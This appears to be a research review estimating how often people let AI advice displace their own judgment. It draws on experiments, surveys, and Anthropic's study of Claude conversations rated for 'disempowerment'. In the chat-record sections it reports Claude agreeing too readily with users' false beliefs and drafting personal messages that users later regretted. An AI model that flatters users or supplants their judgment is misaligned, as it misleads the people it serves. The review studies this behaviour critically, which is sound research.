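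The fall in correct answers is clearer evidence that AI replaced people's own views. In the conditions without rewards, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI but only 9.2% with it, even though they attempted more with it. At least 18 answers in every 100 therefore went from right to wrong. That is about two-thirds of the answers people would have got right, compared with under a third in Shaw and Nave's Study 1. The difference is partly because participants without rewards in Experiment 2 consulted the AI on roughly 90% of the questions, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants consulted it on only half.

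Guessing is reasonable when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the experiments with rewards are a better test of whether people were too willing to answer. In Experiment 2, people with rewards but no AI got 33% of the questions right, declined 21% and so got about 46% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with rewards and AI got 17% right, declined 2% and got about 81% wrong, for a loss of about 38 cents. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, compared with 37.7 for those without AI.

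Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of rewards on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence of this in the three experiments that tested it. Rewards made people somewhat less likely to ask for the AI's answer and slightly more accurate when they had access to it, so at least some people could rely on the AI less when they had a reason to.

### When people reject good advice

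People don't always defer to a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read short accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed work deadlines, and judged whether each was true or a lie. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector. The experimenters had invented the detector and made its verdicts right either 89% or 54% of the time, depending on the group.

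The detector and the participants rated accounts on the same scale, from −50 for a certain lie to 50 for a certain truth. Participants' ratings were on average 19 points closer to the truthful end than the detector's when it rated an account as a lie, but only 5 points closer to the lying end when it rated an account as true. The gap was largest for the accounts that the detector rated as lies with the most confidence.

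Part of that last result may be arithmetic, because a participant who ignored the detector and put every account near the middle would be further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. But this can't explain why people resisted accusations more than verdicts of honesty. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason for doubt, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Participants also tended to overestimate their own ability to spot lies.

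Rejecting the detector's verdicts made people less accurate only when the detector was good. The experimenters measured how well ratings separated truths from lies on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone, but the people using it scored 0.76. The weak detector scored 0.54 and its users 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. People given the accurate detector did much better than those given the weak one, so they were using its verdicts, but too little to match its accuracy.

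The contrast with the film questions may come from how strong people's prior views were. Few participants would have had a firm belief about the colour of an animated turtle, but most people have views about whether a stranger sounds honest. Being able to choose whether to consult the AI doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the lie detector's verdict appeared automatically and so did the AI's answers in Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, where people still stopped saying "I don't know". The tasks differed in many other ways, though, so an experiment would have to vary the strength of people's prior views to test whether it explains the contrast.

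### Advice about people's own lives

Choices about films and puzzles have no consequences after the experiment ends. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial about participants' own problems, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults recruited through Prolific each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed its advice.

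The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups. In eight groups, they discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three settings: whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it gave concrete or general advice, and whether it had information about the participant. The ninth group, the control, talked about hobbies or interests.

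Among people who discussed a problem with the AI, 75.6% later said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who talked about their hobbies. Most of the 75.6% figure therefore doesn't depend on people bringing the AI a serious problem. Some participants may readily say they followed advice, and suggestions about a hobby such as gardening are easy to follow.

Giving GPT-4o information about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two settings had no reliable effect. People who were younger, religious or more experienced with chatbots were more likely to say they had followed the advice.

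Luettgau and colleagues also used a language model to grade how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take to carry out. They found no reliable link between these grades and whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. People with the most severe problems followed it least often, but 62% still did.

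Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. The concern is reasonable, but following high-stakes advice is only a mistake if the advice is bad or the person had better reasons to act differently. During the trial, a separate model screened every reply and replaced those it flagged as potentially harmful. A later review found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages might have contained harmful advice. Most of the participants' problems were also fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as whether to leave a marriage.

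Following the advice didn't leave people noticeably better off than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups didn't differ. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements than people who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Those who were already motivated to change something may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

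The 75.6% figure doesn't measure authority displacement, because the trial didn't record what participants would otherwise have done. A man who already meant to talk to his manager about his workload, for example, would count as following GPT-4o's advice if it suggested that and he did it. So would someone who had no plan, or someone who changed her plan because GPT-4o pointed out something she had missed. The trial also relies on participants' own reports of what they did.

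People who found the advice more surprising were more likely to follow it, which is one hint that they weren't just doing what they had already planned. Surprising advice probably differs more often from what someone had in mind, though people can also be surprised by a good idea on a question they hadn't thought about. A repeat of the trial could ask participants to write down their plans before the conversation, then count those who did something else because of the AI.

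### Personalised models and bad reasons

The UK trial tested a single conversation, while *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), followed 992 people over five days. They talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had access to earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and no personal information in the third.

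After the last session, participants suggested new uses for a household object with help from the AI. Some of the AI's ideas were impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible ones. The study didn't find that those with a personalised model accepted more impossible ideas than the others. People whose model remembered them may have accepted more of the plausible ideas, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons. If it holds up, personalisation made people more open to the AI's suggestions without making them noticeably worse at rejecting impossible ones.

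People with personalised models were at first less receptive to the advice than those without. Over the five days, all three groups became more receptive and found the model more competent and useful. In the UK trial, by contrast, personal information slightly increased the share of people who said they had followed advice. The results don't necessarily conflict, because one is based on people's reactions after each conversation and the other on what they said weeks later about what they had done.

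By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the groups but not in the group whose model used the questionnaire. The fall might be an early sign of AI displacing other advisers. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without AI for the five days, so the fall could also have come from answering daily questions about difficult relationships, which might make people less keen to confide in someone. Feeling less comfortable asking a friend also doesn't necessarily mean asking less often.

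We can't tell from any of these experiments whether people adopted an AI's view because of the reasons given for it or just because it came from an AI. Researchers can test this by keeping the advice the same and changing the reasons. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad.

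If people had been deferring to the AI simply as an authority, the quality of its reasons shouldn't have mattered. Many people therefore seem to read and judge the reasons, at least on moral questions. The share who still follow badly justified advice would be a better estimate of deference than an ordinary follow rate, although it would include people who already agreed with the advice and some who mistook a bad argument for a good one.

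### Why a laboratory rate isn't a prevalence figure

Experimenters decide how often the AI is wrong, and this largely determines how often people end up with a wrong answer. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people consulted a faulty chatbot on 53% of questions and then followed it 80% of the time. If they behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's error rate, the share of all questions on which they adopted a wrong answer would be:

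- with half of the chatbot's answers wrong: 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.21, or 21%;
- with 5% wrong: 0.53 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 2%.

People would probably behave differently with a more reliable chatbot. They might consult it more often and check it less, and so follow a larger share of its remaining mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They chose their questions because Step 3.5 Flash couldn't answer them. The newer models they tried, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

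Experimenters also usually choose questions on which people know very little or are easy to mislead. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer about a film might not accept its answer about her sister. An error in these experiments cost participants 10 or 20 cents, or nothing. Higher stakes could make people more careful, as the rewards did to some extent, but someone frightened about a symptom may also be more willing to accept a confident answer.

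In most of these experiments, the AI also appeared beside every question, and participants may have assumed the researchers wanted them to use it. At home, people have to think of asking a chatbot, and they make many decisions without asking one.

Finally, an experimenter can ensure the AI gives wrong answers often enough to study how people respond. A follow rate of 80% could mean many cases of authority displacement a month or almost none, depending on how often people consult a chatbot about something that matters and how often its answer conflicts with what they, or someone they trust, already think. Estimating those frequencies requires data on what people do outside the laboratory.

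## What do chat records show?

AI companies keep records of what people type to chatbots outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic and two at the University of Toronto.

The study was about "disempowerment". A conversation disempowers a user if it leads them to false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. The study wasn't about authority displacement, but one of its ratings records users who treat Claude as an authority, and two others record users who hand over judgments or decisions.

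### How the study worked

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations for them, in four steps:

1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. **Rating.** A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three measured the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four measured "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: authority projection, attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and vulnerability.
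3. **Description.** Opus wrote a short account of what the user and Claude did in each conversation.
4. **Clustering.** Software grouped similar accounts, and a language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of extended quotations from users.

The researchers could therefore count conversations and read summaries of groups of them, but they couldn't read individual conversations to check whether the ratings were right.

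### Treating Claude as an authority

Sharma and colleagues divide authority projection into four levels.

| Level | How the user treats Claude | Example phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or an equal, disagreeing freely | |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgment than their own | "you know better than me" |
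| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

Opus's instructions were to look for explicit statements. A remark counts if it could be rephrased as "your judgment supersedes mine". Repeatedly asking "what do you think?" or carrying out every suggestion without question doesn't count.

The rating depends on how often the user says such things and about what. Someone who tells Claude that it knows better about nutrition gets a mild rating, while someone who says so on many subjects throughout a conversation gets a moderate one. The instructions are unclear in places. They list a user who completely trusts Claude's judgment on ADHD as a mild example, but a note beside it says that it ranks above mild.

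The clustering covered 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection. If that was all of them, the rate was:

539 ÷ 1,499,397 = 0.00036, or about one conversation in 2,800.

Severe cases made up more than one in 10,000 conversations, or at least 150 of the 539. That leaves at most 389 moderate cases, or 0.026% of all conversations.

Sharma and colleagues write that deference is neither a sign of disempowerment nor inherently a problem, since children, for example, appropriately defer to their parents. They are concerned with whether it leads to distortion.

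Conversations with higher ratings for authority projection were more likely to show signs that distortion had happened. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links of the four factors. But the same model made both ratings from the same text, so a user who wrote dramatically might have scored higher on both.

### Handing over judgments and decisions

The ratings for value judgments and actions come closer to measuring what people do with Claude's answers. Value judgment distortion potential is high when a user repeatedly asks Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a husband's behaviour is abusive, and accepts them. Action distortion potential is high when a user leaves personal decisions to Claude, for example by having it write every message to someone they are dating, but not when a user has it write code.

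The percentages below are calculated from the number of conversations in the clusters, so they depend on the same assumption as the figure for authority projection.

| Rating | Conversations, moderate or severe | Share of all conversations | Severe only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action distortion potential | 13,172 | 0.88% | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 7,883 | 0.53% | About 1 in 2,100 |
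| Reality distortion potential | 7,200 | 0.48% | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Dependence on AI | 3,850 | 0.26% | More than 1 in 10,000 |
| Authority projection | 539 | 0.04% | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The severe rates in the first three rows come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an unofficial summary of the research. It describes the conversations as having "affected user values" and "influenced user behavior", but the ratings measure only the potential for these effects.

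Reality distortion potential is the least related of the three to authority displacement, though it was the most common at the severe level. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as that colleagues were spying on them. Like the flattered user discussed earlier, these people kept their own judgment and probably became more confident in it.

The other two ratings also include conversations in which nobody gave up a view. One cluster with moderate action ratings consisted of about 50 conversations in which users asked for complete news articles to post online. These users delegated the writing but may not have given up any opinion of their own. A conversation can also get a moderate value rating for what the AI wrote. In one example from the instructions, a student asks once whether to study engineering, as her parents want, or art, and the AI sides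 firmly with the parents. The conversation is rated moderate whatever the student goes on to do.

Another example comes very close to authority displacement. A professional keeps asking the AI when to send a message to a client, saying "my gut keeps telling me otherwise". If he then follows the AI, its judgment has replaced his. The published rates don't separate conversations like this from those in which the user started with no view.

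The dependence rating covers some cases in which AI may replace other people's judgment. In one cluster, users asked Claude before eating, taking medicine or seeking care. Most still had some contact with a doctor or other provider, but they consistently bypassed or delayed professional advice because Claude could reassure them immediately. The summary gives no count for this cluster, so its size can't be compared with the 14% in the West Health survey who skipped a visit.

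### Rates by subject

Ratings differed widely by subject, which averages across all conversations don't show. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three kinds of distortion potential. The rate was about 5% for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

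Claude's overall rates are therefore low partly because so many people use it for programming. Suppose relationships account for 5% of the conversations on one chatbot and 20% on another. At a rate of 8%, these conversations would add 0.4 percentage points to the first chatbot's overall rate and 1.6 points to the second's, even if users of both behaved the same way.

Sorting conversations by subject is also imprecise. In notes on the methods of another study, Anthropic gives the example of a conversation about trouble at work that also covers getting on with a colleague, winning promotion and whether the user is burnt out. Counting it as career advice rather than health could change the rate for both.

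### Signs that it happened

In conversations rated moderate or severe for distortion potential, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting having followed Claude's advice. Sharma and colleagues call distortion with such signs "actualized". They found actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), but no actualized distortion of value judgments.

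Some of the action cases look like authority displacement that the users recognised. People sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and came back upset. The summary includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who writes this had their own view and let Claude's replace it, which meets two of the three conditions in the working definition. The summary doesn't show whether they had weighed Claude's reasons.

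The 0.018% is a minimum for action distortion, as the researchers point out, because users are counted only if they return to the same conversation and say they regret what they did. A man who ends a relationship with a message written by Claude isn't counted if he never mentions it again or is glad he sent it. Most people with actualized reality distortion still believed the false idea when the conversation ended.

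Users who regret a decision may also differ from other users who deferred. If Claude's advice turned out well, the user has no reason to come back and complain about following it. Counting cases of regret therefore mostly captures deference that went badly, although authority displacement also includes deference that went well.

### What the authority rating misses and what it wrongly includes

A conversation counts as authority projection only if the user explicitly places Claude above themselves, which excludes a great many conversations. If the woman with the job offer just types "thanks" and turns the job down, her rating is "none" because nothing she wrote elevates Claude.

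Most people who defer to AI probably never say so. The participants who followed the chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments had no need to tell it that it knew better, so a search of their chats for phrases like "I trust you more than myself" would presumably have found very little.

Opus also rated some conversations too high. The researchers sorted the 539 conversations by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser. The second most common was a subordinate, with users who made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Opus rated these conversations moderate or severe, although it was instructed to rate them as none. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this as a fault in the classifier.

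In other conversations, users called Claude "Master" and described themselves as its servant or pet. Some of these users asked it about money and relationships, while others were doing creative role-play or pet play. Unlike the instructions for rating reality distortion, those for authority projection do not exclude knowing role-play. The cluster also includes 15 to 20 cases with comments such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in the AI's replies. These cases show little about how a user makes decisions.

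The titles users give Claude can also be a misleading sign of deference. One cluster with moderate ratings includes users who called Claude "Sensei", "Maestro" or "boss", but many of them still corrected its mistakes or argued with its recommendations. In some places, "boss" is just a friendly way to address a shopkeeper.

These errors can't be subtracted precisely, because Opus assigned the roles by reading summaries of eight clusters, not the 539 individual conversations. If a summary describes both role-play and real decisions, the cluster's size doesn't show how many conversations contain each.

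At most 539 conversations could have been wrongly included, but many more could have been missed. If one conversation in 500 involved someone silently adopting Claude's view over their own, the total would be about 3,000. Counting authority projection therefore probably underestimates authority displacement, though this depends on an assumption about how common silent deference is, which can't be checked with this data.

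### How accurate are the ratings?

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Exact agreement was among the highest for authority projection, while action distortion potential was harder to rate.

A one-level difference can still change the count of moderate or severe cases. If the person chose mild and Opus chose moderate, the conversation would be counted only under Opus's rating. The agreement figures also don't show whether Opus tended to rate too high or too low.

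The test has other limits:

- Only one person rated the conversations, so we don't know how often two people would agree with each other.
- All 50 conversations were in English. Some of the titles in the clusters, such as "Shifu" and "Maestro", come from other languages, and the test can't show how well Opus handles polite forms of address in them.
- The researchers deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier had rated as severe. This helps to test the rare levels, but it says little about how often Opus flags an ordinary conversation by mistake.

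Such mistakes matter a great deal when cases are rare. Suppose Opus wrongly gave a moderate or severe rating for authority projection to one in every 400 conversations that passed the screening. That would produce about 275 false cases, or half of the 539. A test of 50 conversations would probably not contain a single example of the mistake. (Correcting a rate for errors like this requires better estimates of how often they occur.)

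The researchers tested the screening model separately on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The model discarded about 9% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for an amplifying factor, and about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for distortion potential. These losses are fairly small. But the model discarded 78% of all conversations in the test and 93% in the main study, so the two sets were quite different, and it may have missed a larger or smaller share of cases in the main study. The test also treated Opus's ratings as correct.

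Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates. They also noticed while developing the method that the summaries didn't always match the conversations, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single phrase in a summary.

### Did deference increase during 2025?

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time but keeps conversations longer if users gave feedback on them. To look for changes over time, the researchers applied the same ratings to 563,612 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025.

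The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, and so did the share with amplifying factors. Both stayed below 10%. Vulnerability rose most, with moderate cases reaching about 4% of rated conversations, while authority projection rose less. The same model rated every month's conversations with the same instructions, so a change in method can't explain the rise.

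Several other things could explain the rise. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharpest increase. If the new models were the only cause, the rise should have appeared at once, but it took several months. Among the conversations users rated, a growing share were about personal subjects and a shrinking share about software. This shift explains at most part of the rise, because rates went up within the riskiest subjects too.

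The people who rate conversations may also have changed. As models improve, users have fewer failed tasks to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of what they rate. The share of thumbs up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems. Longer conversations could also raise the rates, by giving users more chances to say something that counts toward them.

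The trend is therefore evidence that flagged conversations became more common among those that users rated, but it doesn't show that a larger share of users deferred to Claude.

### Users like the flagged conversations

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of all rated conversations. For all three kinds of distortion potential, the share was higher among conversations where the potential was moderate or severe. The share was much lower than average among conversations with actualized action distortion, probably because Opus identified many of them by the user's regret.

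A user may approve of a conversation because it gave them useful help. The rating covers everything up to that point, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. But the result means a company can't find people who defer by looking for unhappy users, because someone who believes Claude has solved their marriage problem is likely to click thumbs up.

Companies use people's preferences to train chatbots, so the researchers tested whether this encourages disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose among them. Choosing by score changed the share of disempowering replies little.

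One example shows how small the difference can be between a reply that counts as disempowering and one that doesn't. An overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten and has a report to finish asks the AI to "just decide for me". In both replies, the AI tells the user to eat first and then return to the report. In the one that counts as disempowering, it gives orders, while in the other it ends by asking which option seems more manageable. A user who followed either reply without thinking would have deferred just as much.

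### Other records of conversations with Claude

Anthropic (2026) also let three outside research groups study Claude conversations using Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and could publish whatever it found, subject to checks on matters such as privacy and accuracy.

The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This is compatible with only 0.88% of conversations having moderate or severe action distortion potential, because people can delegate a task without giving up their own judgment. For example, a solicitor who has Claude draft a letter to her instructions can still decide what it should say.

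The Stanford group also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. The remaining quarter doesn't measure how many people deferred. Someone may let Claude lead because they are learning a new subject, and someone who sets the direction may still accept a wrong answer.

In early results from the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. This is one of the few findings from real conversations that bear on whose view prevails, but it doesn't show how the arguments ended. Some users may have objected at first and given in later, and others may have accepted the disagreement in silence. The finding also combines refusals to do a task with disagreements over facts or advice.

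Chatbots may not contradict people very often. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. Claude rated whether it had pushed back, and Anthropic had people check its ratings using conversations that users had agreed to share. But pushing back includes refusing unsafe requests, so the figure doesn't show how often Claude disagreed with what a user thought.

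The results also depend on how researchers word their questions, because Claude answers them for each conversation and nobody can check its answers against the original text. The outside groups therefore practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when the groups used them on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's larger share of casual and creative conversations.

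### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI's records cover far more people, but its published figures measure different behaviour. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper written with outside economists, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues classified about half of users' messages as requests for information or advice. About 2% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The paper reports what people asked about, but not whether they already had an opinion or changed it after reading the answer.

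In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week and about 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Neither figure measures deference, since someone can be attached to a chatbot and still ignore its advice. The share of people was five times the share of messages, so estimates from chat records can depend heavily on which is counted.

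Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions so that others could compare Claude with other chatbots. They expect the rates to vary, because chatbots behave differently and attract different users. People could also apply the instructions to a public collection such as WildChat, then read the flagged conversations and count how many were role-play.

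## Who and what do the figures leave out?

The Claude records cover one chatbot's users for one week, and most of the surveys cover adults in a few rich countries. Deference may be more or less common among the people and systems they leave out, so the figures may understate or overstate how common it is overall.

### Children and teenagers

Most of the surveys discussed so far excluded anyone under 16 or 18. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86% used AI in some form and 24% used it every day. Most said they would turn to a person first if they had the choice.

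| Topic | A trusted adult first | An AI chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about their future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

Among children who used AI daily, 27% would ask a chatbot first about their health. This figure doesn't show whether they would also ask someone else. A child who asks a chatbot about a rash may still show it to a parent.

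Children may be more willing than adults to believe what they read. In the same survey, 42% thought AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 35% said it can't. That second share was only slightly higher, at 37%, among children who claimed to know a lot about AI. But 77% of those who used AI said they usually try to solve a question themselves first, so many of them have a view of their own before they see the AI's answer.

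Estimates for teenagers also vary widely. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all children. Its question covered all kinds of AI and included "less than once a month" as an answer, which may have prompted children to count a single occasion.

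Asking parents instead of teenagers would miss many users. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of the 1,458 teenagers in Pew's survey had used a chatbot. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* reports that only 51% of their parents said their teenager had used one.

Leaving children out probably makes deference look slightly rarer than it is. If children made up an eighth of the population aged 9 and over, and 10% of them deferred in a month, compared with 5% of adults, including them would raise the overall figure from 5% to about 5.6%.

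### Older people and people who are offline

Surveys that miss people who don't use AI overstate the share of all adults who defer to it. In Quinnipiac's phone survey, 27% of US adults had never used AI, compared with 2.4% in Clear Spark Digital's online survey. If 5% of users defer to AI in a given month, that would be 4.9% of all adults based on the online sample, but 3.7% based on the phone sample.

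Older people use chatbots less, but the Oxford survey found that they were somewhat more likely to trust chatbots on health, law and elections. A sample with too few older people could overstate how many people use chatbots and understate how much users trust them. Overstating use probably matters more, since people who never use a chatbot can't follow its advice directly.

People who have never used AI can still follow its advice second-hand. If a woman asks a chatbot about her father's tablets and tells him to stop taking them, the chatbot's advice may replace his doctor's. A survey that asks him only about his own use of AI would miss this.

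### Africa, Asia and Latin America

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Applying an American or British figure to the whole world would therefore overstate how common deference is.

People who do use AI in these regions may defer to it more often. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Shivani Kapania and colleagues published a study based on 32 interviews and a survey of 459 people in India. About 79% of those surveyed were willing to accept decisions made by AI. Kapania and colleagues used the term "AI authority" for people letting AI influence what they did without much evidence of what it could do. Some users forgave its mistakes or blamed themselves for them, and those who blamed themselves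 had little reason to trust it less next time.

Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 affluent people in India online and found that 63% fully trusted AI to deliver without needing to verify its output. Because the sample was limited to affluent people interviewed online, the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the country. It also measures trust rather than deference, and Ipsos describes many of these users as still applying their own judgment to check results.

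A country where few people use AI can have a low overall rate of deference even if its users defer often. If 60% of people in one country use chatbots and 5% of those users defer in a month, 3% of the population defers. If 10% of people in another country use them and 20% of those users defer, the figure is 2%, even though users there are four times as likely to defer. No study found so far reports both numbers for any country in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

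Language adds to the uncertainty, since the human check of the Claude ratings covered only conversations in English.

### Users of other chatbots

Claude accounts for a small part of AI use. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 59% of the teenagers in Pew's survey had used ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and only 3% Claude. Nine percent had used Character AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters.

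Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality at the rates found for Claude. This assumes that people use both chatbots for the same things. A chatbot with fewer programmers among its users would probably have a higher rate. A chatbot that contradicts its users less often might flatter them more but give them fewer occasions to drop their own view.

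We can't tell whether Claude's records understate or overstate how common deference is among chatbot users in general. The records come only from the consumer version of Claude, so they leave out companies that build the same model into their own products. Outside researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems, as Bengio and colleagues note, so they can't easily fill these gaps.

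### Summaries in search results

Many people read AI's answers without opening a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to share them. Of these adults, 58% made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The records contained 12,593 such searches, an average of about 14 across all 900 adults.

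People clicked a link in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with a summary (26%) than one without (16%).

This suggests that people seldom check a summary against its sources, but two features of the data weaken that conclusion. Google showed summaries mostly for long searches and questions, which may need fewer clicks than a search for a shop's website. Pew Research Center recorded only what people did next, so it would count someone who typed a second search to check the answer as continuing to search.

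Links may reassure people who never click them. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, reports that people often assumed a chatbot had read and understood the sources it linked to, and so largely assumed that its answer matched them.

Most searches concern things the person has no view about, so probably only a tiny share involve authority displacement. That share could still matter because there are so many searches. If one summary in 1,000 replaced someone's own judgment, the 900 people would have had about 13 cases between them in a month, affecting up to 1.4% of them. None of these cases would appear in a study of chatbot conversations.

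### Software that suggests and agents that decide

AI is also built into email programs, word processors and other software people use at work. The proportion of US workers who used general-purpose AI grew from 30% to 46% between December 2024 and mid-2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Someone who accepts a suggested reply or a ready-made meeting summary may not think of this as consulting AI, so questions about chatbots would miss it.

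In this kind of software, accepting the AI's version is often easiest. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Some may have left mistakes they noticed because fixing them was tedious. They would then have relied on the AI without deferring to it, so a count of uncorrected mistakes would overstate deference.

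Agents can remove the choice altogether. Suppose a man who normally chooses his own hotels asks an agent to book one, and it rejects the small family-run hotel he would have picked and books a chain. He sees only the confirmation, so he never learns that the agent's judgment differed from his. No survey could find this case by asking him about disagreements with AI.

To count such cases, researchers would need the list of options the agent rejected, and would have to ask the user to choose from it without telling them what the agent had picked. No study found so far has done this. Leaving out built-in AI and agents therefore probably makes authority displacement look rarer than it is, although some users deliberately hand over choices they don't care about.

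### Professionals who defer for other people

A professional's deference can affect people who never consulted an AI. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 scans a year and accepts the AI's reading over her own on 1% of them. A survey of people who defer would count her once and leave out the 100 patients, who may not know that an AI was involved.

If an official adopts an AI's recommendation for how to assess benefit claims over his own first judgment, that one act of deference could affect 50,000 claimants. Researchers should therefore count the people who defer separately from the people their decisions affect.

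Bengio and colleagues report evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Older research on aviation and monitoring tasks found that people both follow a system's wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Missed problems are especially hard to count because no recommendation was recorded to compare with what the person did. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the software's design and whether people have to answer for their decisions, so a rate from one hospital may not apply to another, let alone to a court.

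*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) notes that courts have sanctioned lawyers for relying on unverified AI citations. The number of sanctions doesn't measure how often lawyers defer to AI, because a judge has no reason to penalise a lawyer whose unchecked citation turns out to be real.

Surveys and chat records therefore probably understate how many people AI's judgment affects. These sources don't show whether professionals defer more or less often than everyone else. Professionals' training gives them better reasons to disagree with AI, but they have less time to act on those reasons when they are busy.

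### Volunteers in online panels

Many of the surveys and experiments recruited people who regularly answer online questionnaires for pay. Jost (2026) argues that recruitment shapes who responds and how they engage, and that trust and judgments of credibility may differ by recruitment method.

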